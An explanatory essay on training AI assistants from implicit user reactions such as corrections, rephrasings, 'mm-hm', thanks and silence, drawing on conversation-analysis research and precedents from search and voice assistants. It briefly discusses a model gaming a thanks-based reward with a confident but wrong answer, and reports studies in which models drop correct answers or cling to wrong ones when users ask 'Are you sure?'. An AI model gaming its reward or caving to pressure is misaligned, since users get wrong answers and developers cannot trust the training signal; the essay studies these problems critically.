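# Using conversational repairs and backchannels as implicit reward signals for assistants

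## What implicit feedback is and how it could train an assistant

Implicit feedback is evidence about the quality of an assistant's reply that comes from what the user does next rather than from a rating. Users of assistants such as ChatGPT or Claude rephrase their questions, correct misunderstandings, say thanks, fall silent or leave. Developers want to train assistants on these reactions, so that an assistant becomes more likely to give the kind of reply that served people well and less likely to give the kind they had to fix. Search engines and voice assistants were trained on such reactions long before today's chatbots existed, so the method already has a track record, including known problems.

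### An example conversation

In an invented example, Priya is closing the accounts for a work trip to Lisbon. Her shared folder holds a budget from before the trip and an expenses sheet from after it. She asks the assistant, "How much was the Lisbon trip?" It answers €2,400, which is the budget figure. Priya rephrases, "What did we spend in Lisbon in total?" The assistant gives €2,400 again, now with a breakdown. "No, I meant the other file," she writes. The assistant opens the expenses sheet and reports €2,815. Priya types "ok thanks" and closes the window. The correct total is €3,115. The assistant missed a €300 hotel bill on the sheet's second tab, and Priya could not have known this from the conversation.

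Priya's rephrasing suggests that the first reply was wrong but doesn't show how. Her wording was partly responsible, since a budget is a reasonable place to look up what a trip "was". Her correction is much more informative because it marks the second reply as wrong and also names the cause. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) gives a simpler example, in which a user asks for a YES or NO on whether water is wet, gets a full sentence, and writes back "I said YES or NO only." A thumbs-down would not have shown that the user objected to the format rather than the answer.

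"Ok thanks" is harder to interpret because it can equally express delight, resignation or politeness, and here it follows a wrong number. It is even harder to tell why a user leaves. Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009), in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*, studied Google searches after which the user neither clicked anything nor searched again for a day. Depending on country and device, they judged that 19% to 55% of these searches asked for something the results page itself could have answered, such as a weather report. These figures are upper limits on how many searches were answered that way, since the researchers judged from the query and couldn't know whether the user got the answer. People also leave because they have given up. Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *UXBench*, sampled 2,000 complaints to a large Chinese assistant and found that over 83% of the conversations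 ended immediately after a poor attempt to recover.

### How a model learns from a reaction

A language model takes in a prompt (here, the conversation so far) and assigns a probability to every possible reply. Researchers call a model in this role a policy and write it as π(y | x), the probability of reply y given prompt x. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model so that some replies become more likely and others less likely.

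Supervised fine-tuning does this by imitation. Developers collect prompts with good replies, and training makes those replies more likely. Reinforcement learning doesn't need example replies. The policy produces a reply, a person or program gives it a numerical score called the reward, and training makes high-reward replies more likely. The crudest scheme for Priya's conversation would be +1 for thanks and −1 for a correction.

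The source of the reward depends on the task. Software can often check answers in mathematics or programming. Much of ordinary conversation has no such check, so developers rely on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a model that can follow requests. They then gather people's preferences and use them to train a reward model, which predicts how good a reply is. Finally, they generate replies with the policy (the model being trained), score them with the reward model, and optimise the policy for the score.

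The preferences usually come as preference pairs: two replies to one prompt, with one marked as better. The reward model gives each reply a score r, and the standard way of connecting scores to choices, the Bradley–Terry model, is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a response that leads by two points has about an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made. Lambert stresses that the resulting reward is at best a proxy for what developers want, which is why optimising it too hard produces bad results.

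Implicit feedback can supply the labels for these training methods, but its effect depends on which method uses it. If a developer builds a preference pair from Priya's conversation and ranks the expenses reply above the budget reply, the ranking is correct, because €2,815 is closer to the truth than €2,400 and comes from the right file. But if the developer takes her thanks as proof that the expenses reply was good, fine-tuning the model to imitate that reply also trains it to repeat the mistake of skipping the second tab.

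### Ratings and reactions compared

Explicit ratings come from paid annotators, who compare replies, and from ordinary users. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, a paper from Meta, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue against depending on annotators because they judge isolated prompts outside any real task, and because the supply of judgements grows with the labelling budget when it could grow with use. Users can rate replies by pressing thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which costs the developer almost nothing, but hardly any do.

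Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied 372 software developers using an internal coding assistant at Google over nine weeks. The developers left thumbs ratings on 0.6% of about 36,000 turns. The researchers also used a language model to classify the sentiment of the developers' next messages, and found a positive or negative signal in about 8% of turns, though the classifier agreed with human labels only 75% of the time. Hong and colleagues found a wider gap in *UXBench*. Across 40,000 sessions, they counted 65 clicks on the dislike button, compared with 10,337 repeated requests, 4,773 rephrasings and 1,142 other signs of dissatisfaction, or about 250 implicit signals per dislike. They detected these signals using rules based on timing and similar wording, with a language model as a second check, so some are surely false alarms. Even if half were, there would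 still be more than 100 implicit signals per dislike.

Few users rate responses because rating interrupts their work and gives them almost nothing back, whereas rephrasing a request is part of the work. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which draws on thumbs data from Anthropic's Claude, cautions that those who do are a self-selected group who may be more likely to rate notably good or bad conversations.

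Explicit ratings can be unreliable even when users provide them. For *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) collected 148,000 star ratings of machine-translated product titles on eBay. Half the titles had five stars. When three bilingual experts re-rated 1,000 titles, their average ratings did not correlate with the users' (−0.05), and training on the stars did not significantly improve the translations. The experts barely agreed with one another either, so part of the problem was the rating question itself. Training on search behaviour did improve the translations, even though the shoppers weren't trying to rate them. When a shopper typed a query in Spanish and then clicked a translated title, the researchers scored the translation by the share of its words that also appeared in the query.

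Reactions are plentiful, come from real tasks, and require no extra effort from the user, but they are lopsided. About a third of the conversations in the Google study had only one user message, so there was no follow-up to read. Where there was a follow-up, negative sentiment outnumbered positive by about seven to one. Jin and colleagues found the same imbalance in WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations, where 26.5% of user messages were further attempts at a request with some feedback in them and 1.25% were praise. Users have to write again to get a better answer, but not to accept a good one. Developers therefore get many hints of failure and few of success, which makes it very tempting to count silence as approval.

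### The central doubt

An annotator knows she is grading and usually has instructions on what to grade, whereas Priya was having a conversation. Her "ok thanks" ended the exchange politely, and it's a stretch to treat it as a grade for arithmetic. Nam and colleagues are hopeful because of an older finding that people apply social norms to computers without noticing, which is why people's prompts are so expressive. But one of those norms is to thank someone who tried to help, even if they failed.

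*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) shows how badly this can go. The study fine-tuned small models every night on the day's attempts that a separate model judged successful from the user's side of the conversation alone. In one experiment, the simulated customers could see the conversation but not the database that the agent was supposed to change. The separate model interpreted their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it selected for training were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. Simulated customers may well be more gracious than real ones, so the 80% shouldn't be used as an estimate for a live product. The underlying limit also applies outside simulation because, as Kongsilp writes, "a reaction carries no information the user did not have". Priya's reaction could not reflect what was in the second tab because she did not have it.

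A reasonable reply is that an act can be good evidence even if nobody meant it as a grade, as the eBay clicks were. The dispute then depends on whether the errors in users' reactions are random or systematic. Random misjudgements average out over enough conversations. But if politeness and missing information always push users towards approval, more data will only make the developer more confident in a wrong conclusion. Results on real logs are mixed so far. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested whether a model improves when it is trained on the content of users' feedback, beyond whether that feedback was positive or negative. This helped on a benchmark of short questions but not on one with longer and more complex requests.

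### Precedents in search, voice assistants and chatbots

Web search companies had the same problem with clicks. *Beyond Clicks* (Hassan, Shi and colleagues, 2013) took about 6,000 pairs of consecutive queries from a commercial search engine and had people judge whether the first query had succeeded. Treating any click as a sign of satisfaction matched those judgments 39% of the time. Checking only whether the next query was a reformulation, a fresh attempt at the same need, matched them 79% of the time, and combining the two raised this to 84%. As a rule of thumb, the paper took a similar query within about five minutes to mean dissatisfaction.

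The 79% total combines two very different rates. When the method called a search a failure, it was right 98% of the time, but when it took the lack of a reformulation as success, it was right 65% of the time, because many people whose search fails move on without rephrasing it. The 98% is somewhat inflated, since the judges could see the next query when deciding whether the earlier one had worked. Similar queries in quick succession can also follow successful searches. Someone looking up the heights of ten celebrities, for example, may be happy with every answer. *Learning to Personalize for Web Search Sessions* (2020) notes that people may reformulate a query because they are struggling or because they have answered one part of a question and are moving on to the next.

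Search researchers also noticed that a chain of queries yields something like preference pairs without manual labeling, with the later result ranked above the earlier one. *Evaluating the Robustness of Learning from Implicit Feedback* reports that when a human judge preferred one query's top result to the other's, the preferred result came from the later query 70% of the time. That is much better than chance, but it means 30% of these pairs rank the worse result higher.

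Amazon took the idea into a voice assistant. Ponnusamy, Roshan Ghias and colleagues (2019), in *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents*, started from requests like "play maj and dragons", which Alexa can't match to any artist. Some users give up at that point, and others try again until Alexa hears "play imagine dragons". The team took three months of anonymised logs from millions of customers and treated each session as a path through a graph of requests that ends in success or failure. A session counted as a failure if the user cut Alexa off or gave up after an error. Every other session counted as a success. For a troublesome request s, the system then looks for the rewrite t that maximises

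P(success | t) × Σₙ P(reaching t from s in exactly n steps)

Users who make request s often end up making request t, which then tends to work. Alexa replaces s with t without asking the user.

In a live comparison, this cut the rate of defective interactions by more than 30%, and rewrites that clearly helped outnumbered those that clearly hurt by 11.8 to 1. But the system also learned to turn "play carter five by lil wayne" into "play carter four by lil wayne", probably because users who couldn't get the album they wanted had settled for another, which the team counted as a success. Alexa also had an advantage over a general assistant, because huge numbers of people make the same short requests and one person's odd reaction hardly matters. Priya's question about her two files may come up only once. The system also only edited requests and didn't change the model that interpreted them.

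In *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019) trained the chatbot itself. Their "self-feeding" bot made small talk with crowdworkers and estimated from each message whether the partner was satisfied. If so, it stored the partner's message as an example to imitate. If not, it asked, "Oops! Sorry. What should I have said instead?" and learned to predict the answer. Accuracy at picking the right reply out of 20 rose from 30.3% to 39.7% for a bot that began with 20,000 human-to-human examples, and from 44.7% to 46.3% for one that began with 131,000.

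The same team also tried training the bot on its own replies whenever the partner seemed pleased. Accuracy fell from 30.3% to 22.7%. Without the satisfaction filter it fell to 19.3%, so filtering helped a little, but not enough to make the bot's replies good training data. The gains had come from training on what the humans wrote. That part of the method doesn't transfer neatly to an assistant, because the two sides of small talk have the same job, whereas Priya's messages don't show an assistant how to add up receipts.

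Today the logs are far larger and the models far more capable, and at least one company, the maker of the code editor Cursor, has trained on its users' live reactions. The work still has a natural order, starting with understanding what people are doing when they rephrase or write "ok thanks". The developer can then find such reactions in the logs and sort them using one of several taxonomies of feedback types. Next, the developer needs to check the labels against something the user couldn't see, such as the second tab of an expenses sheet. Choosing a training method is worthwhile only after that check, and the developer then has to test whether the new model's answers are better, which a count of thanks can't show. The developer also has to watch for gaming throughout training, because a model rewarded for thanks can get them with a confident but wrong total of €2,815 as easily as with the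 correct €3,115.

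## What repairs and corrections mean in conversation

Conversation analysis is the study of how people manage ordinary talk, based on recordings that researchers transcribe down to the pauses and half-finished words. Harvey Sacks, Emanuel Schegloff and Gail Jefferson developed it in the late 1960s and early 1970s. They couldn't observe what speakers were thinking, so they relied on what anyone could hear the next speaker do. Similarly, a developer with a chat log can't observe what a user thinks of the assistant's reply and has to rely on what the user does next.

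### The next turn as evidence

People show how they understood a turn by the way they reply to it. *Repair after Next Turn* (Schegloff, 1992) uses the example of answering "How are you?" with "Fine". Without setting out to, the person who answers shows that they took the first turn to be finished, to be a question, and to call for a short answer. The first speaker can then compare that understanding with what they meant, and either carry on ("That's good") or correct it.

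A chat with an assistant has the same three steps of prompt, reply and reaction. When the assistant told Priya that the Lisbon trip was €2,400, she could see that it had taken her question as a request for a total, but she had to work out from the number that the total came from the budget. If the reply had named the file, she could have corrected the assistant straight away.

The next turn therefore shows only how a speaker treated what was visible in the other speaker's turn, so Priya's thanks couldn't confirm that the total was correct.

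### How people fix trouble in talk

Repair is how speakers deal with trouble in speaking, hearing or understanding. In *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation*, Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks (1977) chose the word over "correction" because many of the repairs they recorded didn't correct anything. For example, one speaker began to say "the bell", stopped, and said "the doorbell", although "bell" would have done. Obvious errors can also go unrepaired, as when a saleswoman described a perfume as one "which is the newest fragrances" and neither she nor her customer fixed it. The stretch of talk that a repair treats as needing to be fixed is called the trouble source, and anything speakers say can become one.

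Either the speaker or a listener can start a repair, and either can complete it. A speaker who says "this year, I mean this quarter" does both. When Dan said that Al was there that day, Roger started a repair by asking "He is?" and Dan completed it by answering "Well he was". A speaker who can't remember Mr Watts's first name starts a repair, and a listener who supplies the name completes it. When someone described a group in the gym as "playing around", the listener started and completed the repair by changing it to "fooling around".

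Listeners seldom correct a speaker outright. Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks call this a preference for self-correction, a term that describes how conversation is organised, regardless of what the participants want. Speakers get the first chance to fix their words, during their own turn and just after it. Listeners usually wait until the turn is over, and often slightly longer. Even then, they mostly point out the problem and let the speaker fix it, even if they know the answer. In one recorded conversation, a speaker gave the time as three o'clock. The listener said only "I thought it was earlier", and the speaker changed it to two.

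These observations came from English. For *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* (2015), Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues filmed families and friends talking in 12 languages from eight language families, including Mandarin, Siwu (spoken in Ghana) and Argentine Sign Language. They counted cases of other-initiated repair, in which a listener signals a problem with the previous turn, and found 2,053 in 48.5 hours, or about one every 1.4 minutes.

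In every language, listeners used three main kinds of signal. An open request such as "Huh?" leaves the speaker to work out what went wrong. A restricted request such as "Who?" asks about one part of the turn. A restricted offer such as "She had a boy?" proposes an interpretation for the speaker to confirm. People tended to use the most specific signal they could, and usually became more specific if the first attempt failed.

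Open requests often had more to do with the circumstances than with what the speaker had said. Noise raised the estimated chance that a listener would choose one from 39% to 78%, and being busy with something else raised it to 76%. The chance fell to 9% when the turn that caused the trouble was an answer to a question.

The rate of one repair every 1.4 minutes isn't a suitable baseline for chat logs, because users can reread a typed reply and can't mishear it. The ordering by specificity is more useful, because a user who asks "Which hotel?" identifies the unclear part of the reply, while "what?" could refer to anything in it. Since most of an assistant's replies are answers, a bare "what?" after one would be unusual compared with human conversation and worth examining.

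### Three objections with different targets

"What do you mean?", "No, it was 1912" and "No, I meant the other file" all signal trouble, but they differ in whose words the user is trying to fix. A developer who looks only for trouble will treat them alike.

A user who asks "What do you mean?" is identifying the assistant's reply as the problem and leaving the assistant to fix it. The question suggests that the reply was unclear to this user, but not necessarily that it was false.

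Suppose an assistant dates the sinking of the Titanic to 1911 and the user replies, "No, it was 1912." This also identifies a problem in the assistant's reply, but here the user supplies the fix. Adults rarely correct each other this directly and usually soften the correction into a guess or a question. Schegloff and colleagues noticed that adults seem to correct children, and perhaps anyone still learning, more freely, but they offered this exception tentatively because they had few recordings of it. If users treat assistants as learners, a blunt correction may not reflect a serious error. It gives the developer a specific claim to check, but the user could be wrong.

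"No, I meant the other file" is a third-position repair, in which a speaker fixes their own earlier turn after the reply shows that the listener misunderstood it. In one of Schegloff's recordings, a press officer at a civil defence headquarters asks the chief engineer which ones are closed and which are open. The engineer sensibly takes her to mean the shelters and starts pointing them out. She replies, "I don't mean on the shelters, I mean on the roads."

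Schegloff found that these repairs have up to four parts, which almost always come in the same order. The speaker opens with something like "No", accepts an apology or excuse if the other person has offered one ("that's okay"), rejects the misunderstanding ("I don't mean on the shelters") and then gives the repair itself ("I mean on the roads"). The opening "No" sounds like disagreement, but Schegloff argues that it only announces a repair, because the speaker then repairs their own earlier words, not the other person's. A developer can use the same test by asking whose words the user's message changes. "It was 1912" replaces something the assistant wrote, while "I meant the other file" replaces something Priya wrote.

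A user's wording doesn't always make clear whether the assistant made a mistake. *A Multimodal GUI Architecture for Interfacing with LLM-Based Conversational Assistants* (2025) describes a user who tells a banking assistant to transfer 50 euros to Robert and then says "No 40". The user may have changed the instruction or may be correcting the assistant's mistake. As the paper points out, the difference hardly matters for carrying out the request, because the amount should become 40 either way. But it matters a great deal for grading the assistant's first response, because entering 50 was correct if the user had said 50.

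An assistant can still be at fault when a user makes a third-position repair. Priya's first question was ambiguous, but before the assistant's second reply she had asked what they "spent", and the budget was a poor place to look for that. Although her correction was about her own wording, a careful assistant would have made it unnecessary.

Mixed responsibility like this seems to be common. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, used a language model to label 249,834 Claude.ai conversations from April and May 2026. About half contained friction, defined as anything that slowed the user's progress. The labeling model attributed the friction to Claude alone in 38.6% of these conversations and to the user alone in 19.4%, nearly always because the request was underspecified. In the remaining 42.0%, Claude misread the request because it was underspecified.

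These labels are rough. The researchers refined the instructions for each one until the labelling model agreed with them on ten conversations, but they don't report its accuracy on new ones. Even so, unless the split is badly wrong, a developer can't safely treat every sign of trouble as evidence that the reply was bad. The study's "repair" category, which covers half of the conversations with friction, also includes both users fixing the reply and users fixing their own prompt, so the study doesn't show how often each happens.

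### Corrections that arrive late or unannounced

A repair can come long after the words that caused the misunderstanding, because, as Schegloff says, third-position repair follows whichever turn reveals it. A teenager who called a radio phone-in to talk about juvenile delinquency said early on that suburban kids don't "rob" for the goods. A page and a half of transcript later, the host mentioned a kid robbing a store, and the caller then explained that he had meant vandalism such as broken windows. In a chat log, a user's "no, I meant…" at message twelve may concern message three, in which case a developer who assumes it concerns message eleven will blame the wrong reply.

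Speakers sometimes reveal a misunderstanding without saying anything that sounds like a correction. Schegloff describes a visiting researcher, Marty, who asked a receptionist whether she had a calendar. She reached for the one on her desk. Marty then asked, "Do you have one that hangs on the wall?", and she realised that he wanted a calendar to keep. Marty phrased this as a further request and never said that she had misunderstood. Searching a conversation log for "no" or "I meant" would miss this misunderstanding.

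### Rephrasing

Rephrasing is even harder to assign. Speakers often repair their own earlier turns by rewording them or adding examples of what they had in mind. On the same radio phone-in, the host asked a caller with a fear of driving over bridges what the fear was about, and the caller didn't know. The host then asked what kind of fear it was and whether it was a fear of driving off the edge. The caller's first answer was honest and probably as good as the question allowed, so the host was repairing his or her own question.

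*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025) defines a reformulation as a restatement that a user makes because shared understanding has failed, and it identifies one by checking that the new message means the same as the old. But two messages can mean the same thing when nothing has failed, and when something has, the shared meaning doesn't show whether the prompt or the reply was at fault. The check can also miss the best rephrasings, because they change the meaning a little. Priya's "What did we spend in Lisbon in total?" was useful because it ruled out a reading that her first question had left open.

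If the user's second message adds a detail that the assistant needed and couldn't have known, the first reply may have been as good as possible. If it repeats a detail from the first message, the assistant probably ignored that detail. Requests for something new, such as another celebrity's height, belong in neither group.

### Trouble that people let pass

Schegloff and colleagues give a structural reason to doubt that people repair every problem, and therefore that silence means success. A listener who understands a turn well enough to correct it also understands it well enough to move on, and usually does. For example, a user who spots a wrong date in an otherwise useful summary can fix it in their own document and ask for the next thing.

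People also let trouble pass when they haven't understood. *The discursive accomplishment of normality* (Firth, 1996) describes how managers doing business in English, which was nobody's first language, worked to keep the talk looking orderly and normal even when their English wasn't. Later researchers trace the phrase "let it pass" to this article. For *Use of the let it pass strategy among ASEAN English speakers* (2021), researchers filmed English speakers from five Southeast Asian countries and interviewed each afterwards. The speakers had let things they didn't understand go by to keep the conversation flowing. The interviews matter because a transcript of someone who let a problem pass can look just like one of someone who had no problem, and a developer usually has only the transcript.

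*Avoiding initiation of repair in L2 conversations-for-learning* examines native English speakers who also avoid starting repairs with learners, which is one way of treating the learner as a competent speaker.

Even explicit agreement can be weak evidence. Siegel (2018) found that people sometimes agreed to an inaccurate version of what they had meant when the other person seemed to have stronger English. An assistant that asks "Do you mean the pre-trip budget?" is also offering its version of what the user meant. It writes fluently and may seem to know more than the user does, so some users will probably say yes to a wrong guess. The rates from human conversation may not apply here, but a yes from someone who is unsure of the language or the subject deserves less weight than a yes from an expert.

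Silence can also come from several motives at once. *Abdicated Other Correction* discusses a driver, Bess, who said nothing when her elderly passenger, Clara, made a mistake while criticising her driving. Clara then corrected herself, and Bess reacted as though she had been waiting for Clara to notice. Bess may have been waiting, or she may have been quietly furious about the criticism.

The opposite mistake is to take a signal of trouble as proof that the user didn't understand. Schegloff and colleagues remark in a footnote that speakers regularly use other-initiated repair as a "pre-disagreement", which gives the other person a chance to back down before the disagreement is out in the open. A user whose assistant has advised against quitting a job may understand every word and still type "What do you mean?" A developer who scores this as a failure of clarity may be penalizing a clear and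 correct reply because the user disliked it.

### How much of this carries over to machines

*Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants talked with a conversational agent, either by text or through a person who spoke the agent's words aloud. Whether participants believed they were talking to a machine or a person affected how they made repairs. Repair rates from human conversation are therefore a poor guide to what users will do with an assistant.

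The machine's own behaviour also limits what users can do. *An analysis of dialogue repair in virtual assistants* (Galbraith, 2024) found that Google Assistant and Siri used ten repair strategies in English and Spanish but couldn't reproduce a human-like "huh?". In *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026), a survey in four parts of the United States, 82.8% of respondents said they repeated themselves when speech recognition failed. About a quarter said they imitated the voice assistant's way of speaking, and 21.9% said they asked someone else to operate the device. These are self-reports, but they suggest that repetition means something more specific with a voice assistant than in a typed chat, because the most likely cause is that the device misheard.

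The interface also affects how users correct an assistant. *Who's That Player?* (2026) compared two versions of a voice system for asking about sports in extended reality, one that showed users how it had interpreted their question and one that didn't. Users who could see the interpretation were more likely to use explicit correction phrases. If a developer adds such a display, corrections in the logs could go up because users can see the model's mistakes more easily, and the developer could wrongly conclude that the model had got worse.

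The same experiment shows that a follow-up question by itself is weak evidence that the system misunderstood. Participants asked an average of 33.75 follow-ups in trials where the researchers had made the system misinterpret the question, and 27.62 in trials where it interpreted the question correctly.

When an output is long, the user's next turn is weaker evidence of its quality. *Repair after Next Turn* is about conversations in which people hear a whole reply before responding to it. *Repair as Representational Work* (2026), which studies AI-assisted software development, points out that generative systems return outputs much larger and harder to inspect than a chatbot's reply. A user can type "great, now add a login page" without having run the first 400 lines of code. The repair may come days later in a different conversation, or a colleague may make it by hand.

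An assistant's next answer may not reliably show whether an objection was justified. In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026) gave five models 5,111 maths problems, about half of them unanswerable, and followed each answer with scripted challenges such as "Are you sure?" After that question, a DeepSeek model kept only 56.6% of its right answers to solvable problems. GPT-4o kept more than 99% of its right answers, but also over 70% of its wrong ones.

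Those models are now old, and real users vary their challenges more than a script does. But the results are enough to rule out building preference pairs by ranking the answer after a challenge above the answer before it, because that ranking would have been backwards every time the DeepSeek model abandoned a correct answer.

The distinction between users correcting the reply and correcting their own prompt carries over better than the rates do, because it depends on which words the user changes, while the rates depend on how often people choose to object. Someone grading a reply from the user's next message can draw roughly these conclusions.

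| Reaction | Where it locates the trouble | What it shows about the reply | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What do you mean?" | The reply | The user wants more from the assistant before going on | That the reply was wrong, or that the user failed to understand it |
| "Are you sure?" | The answer in the reply | The user has doubts, or wants reassurance | That the answer was wrong, even if the assistant then changes it |
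| "No, it was 1912" | One claim in the reply | The user thinks the claim is false and has an alternative | That the user is right |
| "No, I meant the other file" | The user's own earlier prompt | The reply missed what the user wanted | That the assistant could have known better from the prompt |
| The same request in new words | The prompt, the reply or both | The user probably still lacks something | Which of the two was at fault |
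| "Yes" to "Do you mean the budget?" | Nowhere | The user accepted the assistant's guess | That the guess was correct |
| A new request with no repair | Nowhere | The user went on without raising a problem | That the reply was correct, or that the user had checked it |

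## What backchannels, hedges, thanks and departures mean

Users often react to a reply without repairing anything. They murmur "mm-hm", write "I guess that works", say thanks or close the window. Not all of these reactions show approval, because people also use them to keep a conversation running smoothly or to end it, whether or not they approve of the reply.

### What "mm-hm" does

A backchannel is a short listener response, such as "mm-hm", that doesn't take over the turn. Victor Yngve introduced the idea in 1970, describing a second channel that carries brief messages such as "yes" from listener to speaker while the speaker keeps talking. Other researchers treated these messages as signals of attention or understanding. Schegloff (1982), in *Discourse as an Interactional Achievement*, objected that a listener who says "uh huh" at best claims to be attending or understanding, without demonstrating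 either.

Listeners mainly use "uh huh" to pass up a turn. Whenever a speaker reaches the end of a sentence, the listener could start talking. A listener who says only "uh huh" shows that they expect more and lets the speaker go on. Schegloff calls an "uh huh" used this way a continuer.

A listener who says "uh huh" passes up a chance to start a repair by asking about anything unclear, so people take "uh huh" as a sign of understanding. They also take it as a sign of agreement, because listeners often ask "what?" before they disagree. Both inferences can be wrong. In one recording, a speaker said that a man was going to make his own paintings, the listener said "mm hmm", and the speaker then changed "paintings" to "frames". A training scheme that gave a point for every "mm hmm" would have rewarded the speaker's mistake.

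Some backchannels tell the speaker more than others. Listeners use a continuer such as "mm-hm" to invite the speaker to go on, an acknowledgement such as "right" or "I see" to accept a point the speaker has just made, and an assessment such as "wow" to give their opinion of it. In *Between and Within*, Goodwin (1986) separated assessments from continuers because an assessment treats what the speaker said as remarkable, which is hard to do convincingly without following the details.

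"Yes" may be a continuer, a signal to keep talking, when it comes in the middle of a story, but after a question it is an answer. Even a clear continuer can disappoint the speaker. When a woman who had called a radio phone-in acted out how she had waved at a taxi, the host said "Mm hm". She broke off her story to point out that she was waving her arm in her living room as she spoke, and the host then laughed. Schegloff suggests that the first "Mm hm" may have taken the place of a laugh she was trying to get. He also notes that a listener who gives the same response four or five times in a row may be hinting at fading interest, which a developer would miss by counting each backchannel as a success.

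### Listeners who weren't following

Bavelas, Coates and Johnson (2000), in *Listeners as Co-Narrators*, tested what happens when listeners can't follow a story. They asked students to tell a stranger about a close call, such as a skiing accident, and filmed both people. They sorted the listeners' responses into generic ones, such as nods and "mhm", which would suit almost any story, and specific ones, such as a wince or a phrase that finished the narrator's sentence, which suited only that moment in the story. Analysts who didn't know the hypotheses agreed on this split at least 95% of the time, but the researchers left out smiles and laughs that occurred alone because they couldn't sort them reliably.

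In the first experiment, with 39 pairs, some listeners had to work out how many days remained until Christmas while their partner told a story. Raters who saw only the narrators scored these stories 2.15 out of 5 for how well they were told, compared with 3.10 for stories told to attentive listeners. The plots were equally promising. But the narrators had heard the counting instructions, so they may not have bothered to tell the story well.

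The second experiment, with 24 pairs, removed that problem by keeping the listener's task secret. Half the listeners followed the story closely enough to summarise it. The other half pressed a hidden button whenever they heard a word beginning with "t", so they had to listen closely to the words without following their meaning. This second group gave 0.08 specific responses a minute, compared with 2.21 in the first group, but only about a fifth fewer generic responses.

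Stories again had worse endings when told to listeners who were counting letters, averaging 2.25 faults out of a possible three, compared with 0.40 for the others. One narrator, a former logger, described a falling tree clipping his foot and got a slight nod and a smile. He then rambled on, explaining why this had been dangerous and adding, "I don't know how exciting that is".

People kept saying "mhm" when they weren't following the story, which is the most important result for anyone hoping to use it as a reward. Bavelas and colleagues warn against treating "mhm" as a sign of inattention, because it was also the most common response from people who were listening normally. It therefore does little to distinguish the two groups, whereas a wince at the right moment distinguishes them well.

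They also couldn't show that the listeners' missing winces caused the stories' bad endings. An unresponsive listener makes a story worse, which gives the listener less to react to. A voice assistant and its user could fall into the same loop, so a flat reaction from the user wouldn't show which of them had started it.

### How much "ok" shows

Grounding is the process by which people establish that they have understood each other well enough for their current purposes. Clark and Schaefer (1989), in *Contributing to Discourse*, describe it as a speaker presenting something and a partner giving evidence of having understood it. The evidence comes in different strengths, which they rank roughly from weakest to strongest:

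1. The partner keeps paying attention.
2. The partner goes on to a relevant next turn.
3. The partner acknowledges what the speaker said, with "ok" or a nod.
4. The partner demonstrates understanding, for example by paraphrasing.
5. The partner repeats the speaker's words exactly.

"Ok" is in the middle of the list, but it gives the speaker nothing to check. If Priya had written, "So €2,815 covers the flights, meals and hotel?", the assistant would have had a reason to look for the hotel bill. The order is debatable for an assistant's purposes, because a follow-up such as "How much of that was flights?" ranks below "ok" but arguably shows more. Priya would only ask it if she took the figure to be a total.

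People have good reason to accept weak evidence of understanding, since no exchange would ever end if every acknowledgement needed an equally strong one in return. Clark and Schaefer propose that each piece of evidence can be weaker than the one before, until nobody needs any more. People usually save exact repetition for things like phone numbers, where a small mistake matters.

Even the strongest evidence that a user understood an answer isn't evidence that the answer was right. For example, a user who repeats a phone number back digit by digit has understood it, even if the assistant gave the wrong number.

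### When "I guess that works" means no

People often soften their disagreement. Anita Pomerantz (1984), in *Agreeing and Disagreeing with Assessments*, looked at how people respond to an opinion. Agreement usually comes quickly and is often stronger than the original, as when someone answers "It's a beautiful day" with "It's just gorgeous". Disagreement tends to come later, after a pause, a "well" or a question, and often starts with partial agreement ("Yeah, but…"), so a lukewarm yes can be the start of a disagreement.

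Suppose an assistant proposes moving a meeting to five o'clock on Friday and the user writes, "I guess that works." A human colleague would probably notice the reluctance and offer another time, but a program that looks for positive words will find "works" and record a success.

Text lacks some of the clues available in speech. A two-second pause before a spoken "yeah" can suggest reluctance, but a user who takes two minutes to type it may have been away from the screen. Word choice still helps, so "works" can count for less than "perfect". But some people say "I guess" about everything, and others are unsure of their own plans. The next few messages are often better evidence, because a user who reluctantly accepted a proposed time may soon ask whether there is anything on Monday.

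The pattern reverses when speakers criticise themselves. Pomerantz found that people tend to disagree promptly with a remark like "I'm so stupid", but delay and soften agreement. If an assistant apologises for a poor summary and the user writes "no, it's fine", the user may only be giving the expected answer. Reassurance should count for less when it follows an apology.

Pomerantz studied conversations between people, and users may be blunter with a machine. That would make hedges easier to interpret. If users who want to refuse do so outright, "I guess that works" is more likely to be a sincere but unenthusiastic yes.

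### Thanks and goodbyes

Someone who stops talking on the telephone leaves the other person wondering whether they have finished. *Opening Up Closings* (Schegloff and Sacks, 1973) describes how callers avoid this. Before the goodbyes, one of them says something like "okay" or "well", which adds nothing to the topic and gives the other a chance to raise anything they haven't mentioned. If the other caller also says "okay", they can both say goodbye. A caller who says this "okay" passes up a chance to talk, as with "uh huh", but does so to let the conversation end.

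Priya's "ok thanks" is a typical closing of this kind. It shows that she had nothing else to ask, which would also have been true if the total had been correct. People also thank those who tried to help but failed, as Kongsilp's simulated customers did.

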